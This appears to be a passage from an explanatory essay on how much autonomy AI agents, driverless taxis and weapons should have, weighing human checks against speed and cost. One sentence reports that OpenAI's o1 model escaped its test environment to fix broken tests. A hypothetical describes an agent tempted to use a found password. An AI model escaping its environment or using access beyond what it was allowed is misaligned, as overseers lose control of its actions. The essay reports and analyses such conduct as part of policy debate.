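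They based this analysis on earlier research, product descriptions, surveys and news articles, and did not measure how much harm systems cause at each level of autonomy. The proposal also depends heavily on their definition of a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run new code. An agent that works on a copy of a project, on a computer with no internet connection, presumably stays within such constraints, but one that has its owner's passwords and can change live systems may not. The proposal is most convincing as a demand for secure limits around agents, since a ban on agents that write code would cover many useful and fairly safe products.

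Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. But human judgement helped because the staff had independent evidence and enough time to examine it, and a supervisor of an AI agent may have neither.

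The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes stopping the development of systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three at once. His proposal would allow a driverless taxi that acts alone but can only drive, a chess program that can beat anyone but only at chess, and a chatbot that can discuss any subject but cannot act on what it says.

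He argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, so a system that had it could replace them wholesale. If its abilities also far exceeded ours, he thinks we couldn't understand or predict it well enough to control it. Even if researchers learned to make such systems do what people want, he would still worry about a few companies gaining enormous power and rival countries going to war over the technology.

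Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps partly through security features in those chips. Developers of systems that are high on all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. According to the essay's website, *Keep the Future Human*, many narrow systems that already outperform people, including some that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, use far less computation than the caps would allow.

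The caps would therefore still allow a lot of useful AI, but computation is only an indirect measure of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computation, so regulators might have to keep lowering the cap. A company can also make a general model much more autonomous just by giving it tools and permission to use them, which may take little extra computation. The liability rule deals with this better because it would give the company a reason to hesitate before granting that permission.

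### Microsoft's draft code

Some developers have begun to write limits for themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team that would build "subordinate" and controllable superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. On 14 September 2026, the company published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for the models it develops itself. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

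Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Suppose an agent has to finish a report by noon but isn't allowed to open one of the files it needs. If it finds a colleague's password in an old email, it should not use the password and should tell its user that it can't finish the report.

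A model could follow this code and still work unsupervised for days, because the code mostly covers what the model should do when its task conflicts with human control. The code also works only if the model obeys it, and good behaviour learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations. When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet used it in training, and it intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

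### The pressure to build agents

Gwern argues that people who choose tools will keep losing to people who choose agents, partly because a person in the loop limits how fast everything else can go. Suppose a machine spends five minutes on a request and a human reviewer spends another five. If engineers make the machine ten times faster, the request still takes 5.5 minutes. Removing the reviewer as well would cut this to half a minute. Before the improvement, removing the reviewer would have made the process twice as fast, but now it makes it 11 times as fast. The temptation to remove people therefore grows as machines improve.

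Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperatures at which a reaction occurs. If she has to choose all her experiments in advance, she may need to test nearly every temperature, but if she can choose each one after seeing the last result, she can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about ten tests. Likewise, an AI that chooses its own data and experiments can learn much more efficiently than one limited to a fixed dataset.

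This is a good argument for letting AI systems choose what to investigate, but it doesn't show that they should do so unsupervised. The chemist could keep most of the benefit by letting an AI propose each of the ten experiments and approving them herself. Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. That is true if the agent knows when to hold back, which people who favour tools doubt.

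Events so far have supported the economic argument. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, fearing that one might drain a customer's bank account. By November, Amazon was suing Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that AI companies are making their systems more like agents because users want them to. It adds that developers who want a docile tool can't be sure of getting one, because training a model to solve harder problems also tends to make it take more initiative. For example, OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

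This fits Müller's view that autonomy brings both productivity and risk. But predicting that companies will build agents does not justify building them. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents. If competition is the main obstacle to restraint, a rule that binds every competitor should work better than one company's promise, which is why Aguirre wants governments to act.

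### Better without a driver?

Sometimes people make a system worse by taking part in it. Gwern describes chess teams made up of humans and computers. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the humans helped a great deal by choosing among the moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Driverless taxis provide more important evidence, because human drivers kill people. Waymo, which runs such taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

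The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is large, and 270 million miles is a lot of driving. We can learn much less about deaths from that distance. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths over 270 million miles with average human drivers. With so few, even a big improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck.

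On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to drive on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

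These incidents don't contradict the crash figures, because injury statistics leave out a car that drives towards a police roadblock and hurts nobody. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake on the same day, which seldom happens with a city's human drivers.

California's response also suggests an alternative to bringing back the driver. The state left the cars just as autonomous but let them drive in fewer places. Regulators can do this fairly easily with a machine that has one job and a map, but specifying where a general agent may work would be harder.

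### What is a person's check worth?

People who favour restraint and people who favour autonomy often have different kinds of action in mind. A simple calculation helps show when each side has the better case. Let *p* be the chance that an action goes wrong without a human check, *q* the chance that it goes wrong with one, *H* the harm from the error and *c* the burden of the check, including the delay. The check is worth having, on average, when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *c*.

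Suppose a company's agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and checking each action costs £1 and reduces this to 0.1%. If each error is a mistaken refund that costs £50, the check saves 0.009 × £50 = 45p per action on average, so the company should let the agent work alone. If each error destroys a record worth £5,000, the check saves £45 and is worth doing. But if the company keeps backups and can restore any record for £20, the check saves only 18p. The backups make it reasonable to give the agent more autonomy, even though its error rate is the same.

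**Reversibility** therefore matters as much as how serious an error looks at first. **Speed** can matter even more. In an emergency like the Uber crash, waiting for a person makes a collision more likely, so *q* is higher than *p*, and the check would do harm even if it were free. For the same reason, a person can do little to supervise share trades made in thousandths of a second. But removing people from trading is also dangerous. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, before the staff could work out what was wrong.

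The calculation also requires someone to specify what counts as an error. The rules of chess define errors perfectly, and a list of collisions defines them reasonably well for a taxi, but they are much harder to define for an agent that has to "improve relations with our suppliers". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Success at verifiable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do open-ended tasks alone. A human checker may struggle with open-ended work too, so giving the agent a narrower job may help more than adding a supervisor.

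When the possible harm is extremely large, the calculation gives little guidance. Aguirre fears a permanent loss of human control, which would leave no chance to learn by trial and error. If *H* is that large, the answer depends almost entirely on *p*, and there is no track record from which to estimate whether *p* is one in ten or one in a billion. The calculation also ignores who bears the harm. A taxi company may save money by removing the driver, but a pedestrian hit by the taxi does not share in the savings.

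### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners and governments have argued about a legal limit on autonomy longer for weapons than for any other technology. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some navies have for decades used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. These are among the least controversial autonomous weapons because a sailor would have only seconds to react, a fast missile is fairly easy to specify as a target, and few civilians are usually nearby. None of these reasons applies to a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters.

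Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that soldiers have to make judgements that nobody knows how to turn into rules. Under the laws of war, soldiers must judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, and whether a fighter is surrendering or badly wounded and so no longer a lawful target. Opponents also fear that cheap weapons that need no operators would let a small group kill many people, and that two countries' machines could escalate a fight before either government understood what was happening. Some add Sparrow's argument that nobody could be responsible for the deaths.

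Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, raised a different objection in 2013. He questioned whether it could ever be right for machines to decide whom to kill, because they cannot appreciate the value of a human life. This objection doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are. Someone who accepts it could oppose a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, but they would have to explain why the way the decision is made matters more than the lives the weapon would save.

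Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that autonomy can have moral advantages in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of its target, and that it wouldn't kill out of fear or revenge. Erich Riesen (2022), in *The moral case for the development and use of autonomous weapon systems*, argues that such weapons would spare soldiers psychological and moral harm as well as physical danger. He also thinks they could eventually make less lethal kinds of warfare possible. His argument covers only weapons that can reliably obey the laws of war.

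A ban also faces practical objections. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update might turn the first into the second, so inspectors would struggle to catch cheats. Armies also have strong reasons to cheat, because an enemy can jam the radio link that a human pilot needs. Gwern describes how the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and retain enough drone pilots, and mentions signs that workload was leading drone supervisors to give approval without proper review. A treaty that required only a human signature on each attack could therefore achieve very little.

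The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more detailed limits in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would face restrictions on what kinds of target they could attack, and on where and for how long they could operate, and people would have to be able to intervene. These rules limit a weapon's flexibility as well as its autonomy. They would probably allow the naval guns but not the drone over the town.

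Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that called for further talks, with three against and 15 abstaining. The UN Secretary-General had urged governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. But talks under the Convention require consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. Russia and the United States have both resisted a binding treaty. A group of government experts was due to submit its work on possible elements of an agreement to the Convention's review conference in November 2026. At the start of December 2026, no treaty that specifically limits autonomous weapons was in force.

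### Changing the institutions instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think debates about AI focus too much on the systems and too little on the organisations around them. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it has effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

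A hospital that uses an agent to manage appointments could follow this advice by keeping a separate copy of its schedule, making sure staff can still run a clinic by hand, and giving patients someone to complain to. These measures reduce the damage from an error, whatever caused it. They would have helped when the counter overflowed in the Washington hospital's computer in 1989. Aguirre could reply that no institution can recover from a superintelligence that has escaped human control. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, so they and Aguirre disagree largely about what future systems will be able to do.

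Institutions also determine how much authority a system has in practice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI or other automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could reject the software's suggestions and made the final decision. The bankers had to tell customers about loan refusals that an automated system had made. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their sample is too small to show how common it is, but simpler software would not solve the bankers' problem. They would still need reasons to give customers and alternatives to offer them.

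Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", from which other developers could learn how an agent behaves and how much it involves its user. A certificate would help a bank choose an agent that asks for approval before it refuses a loan. The bank would still have to decide which employee receives the request, and whether that employee has the time and authority to reject it.
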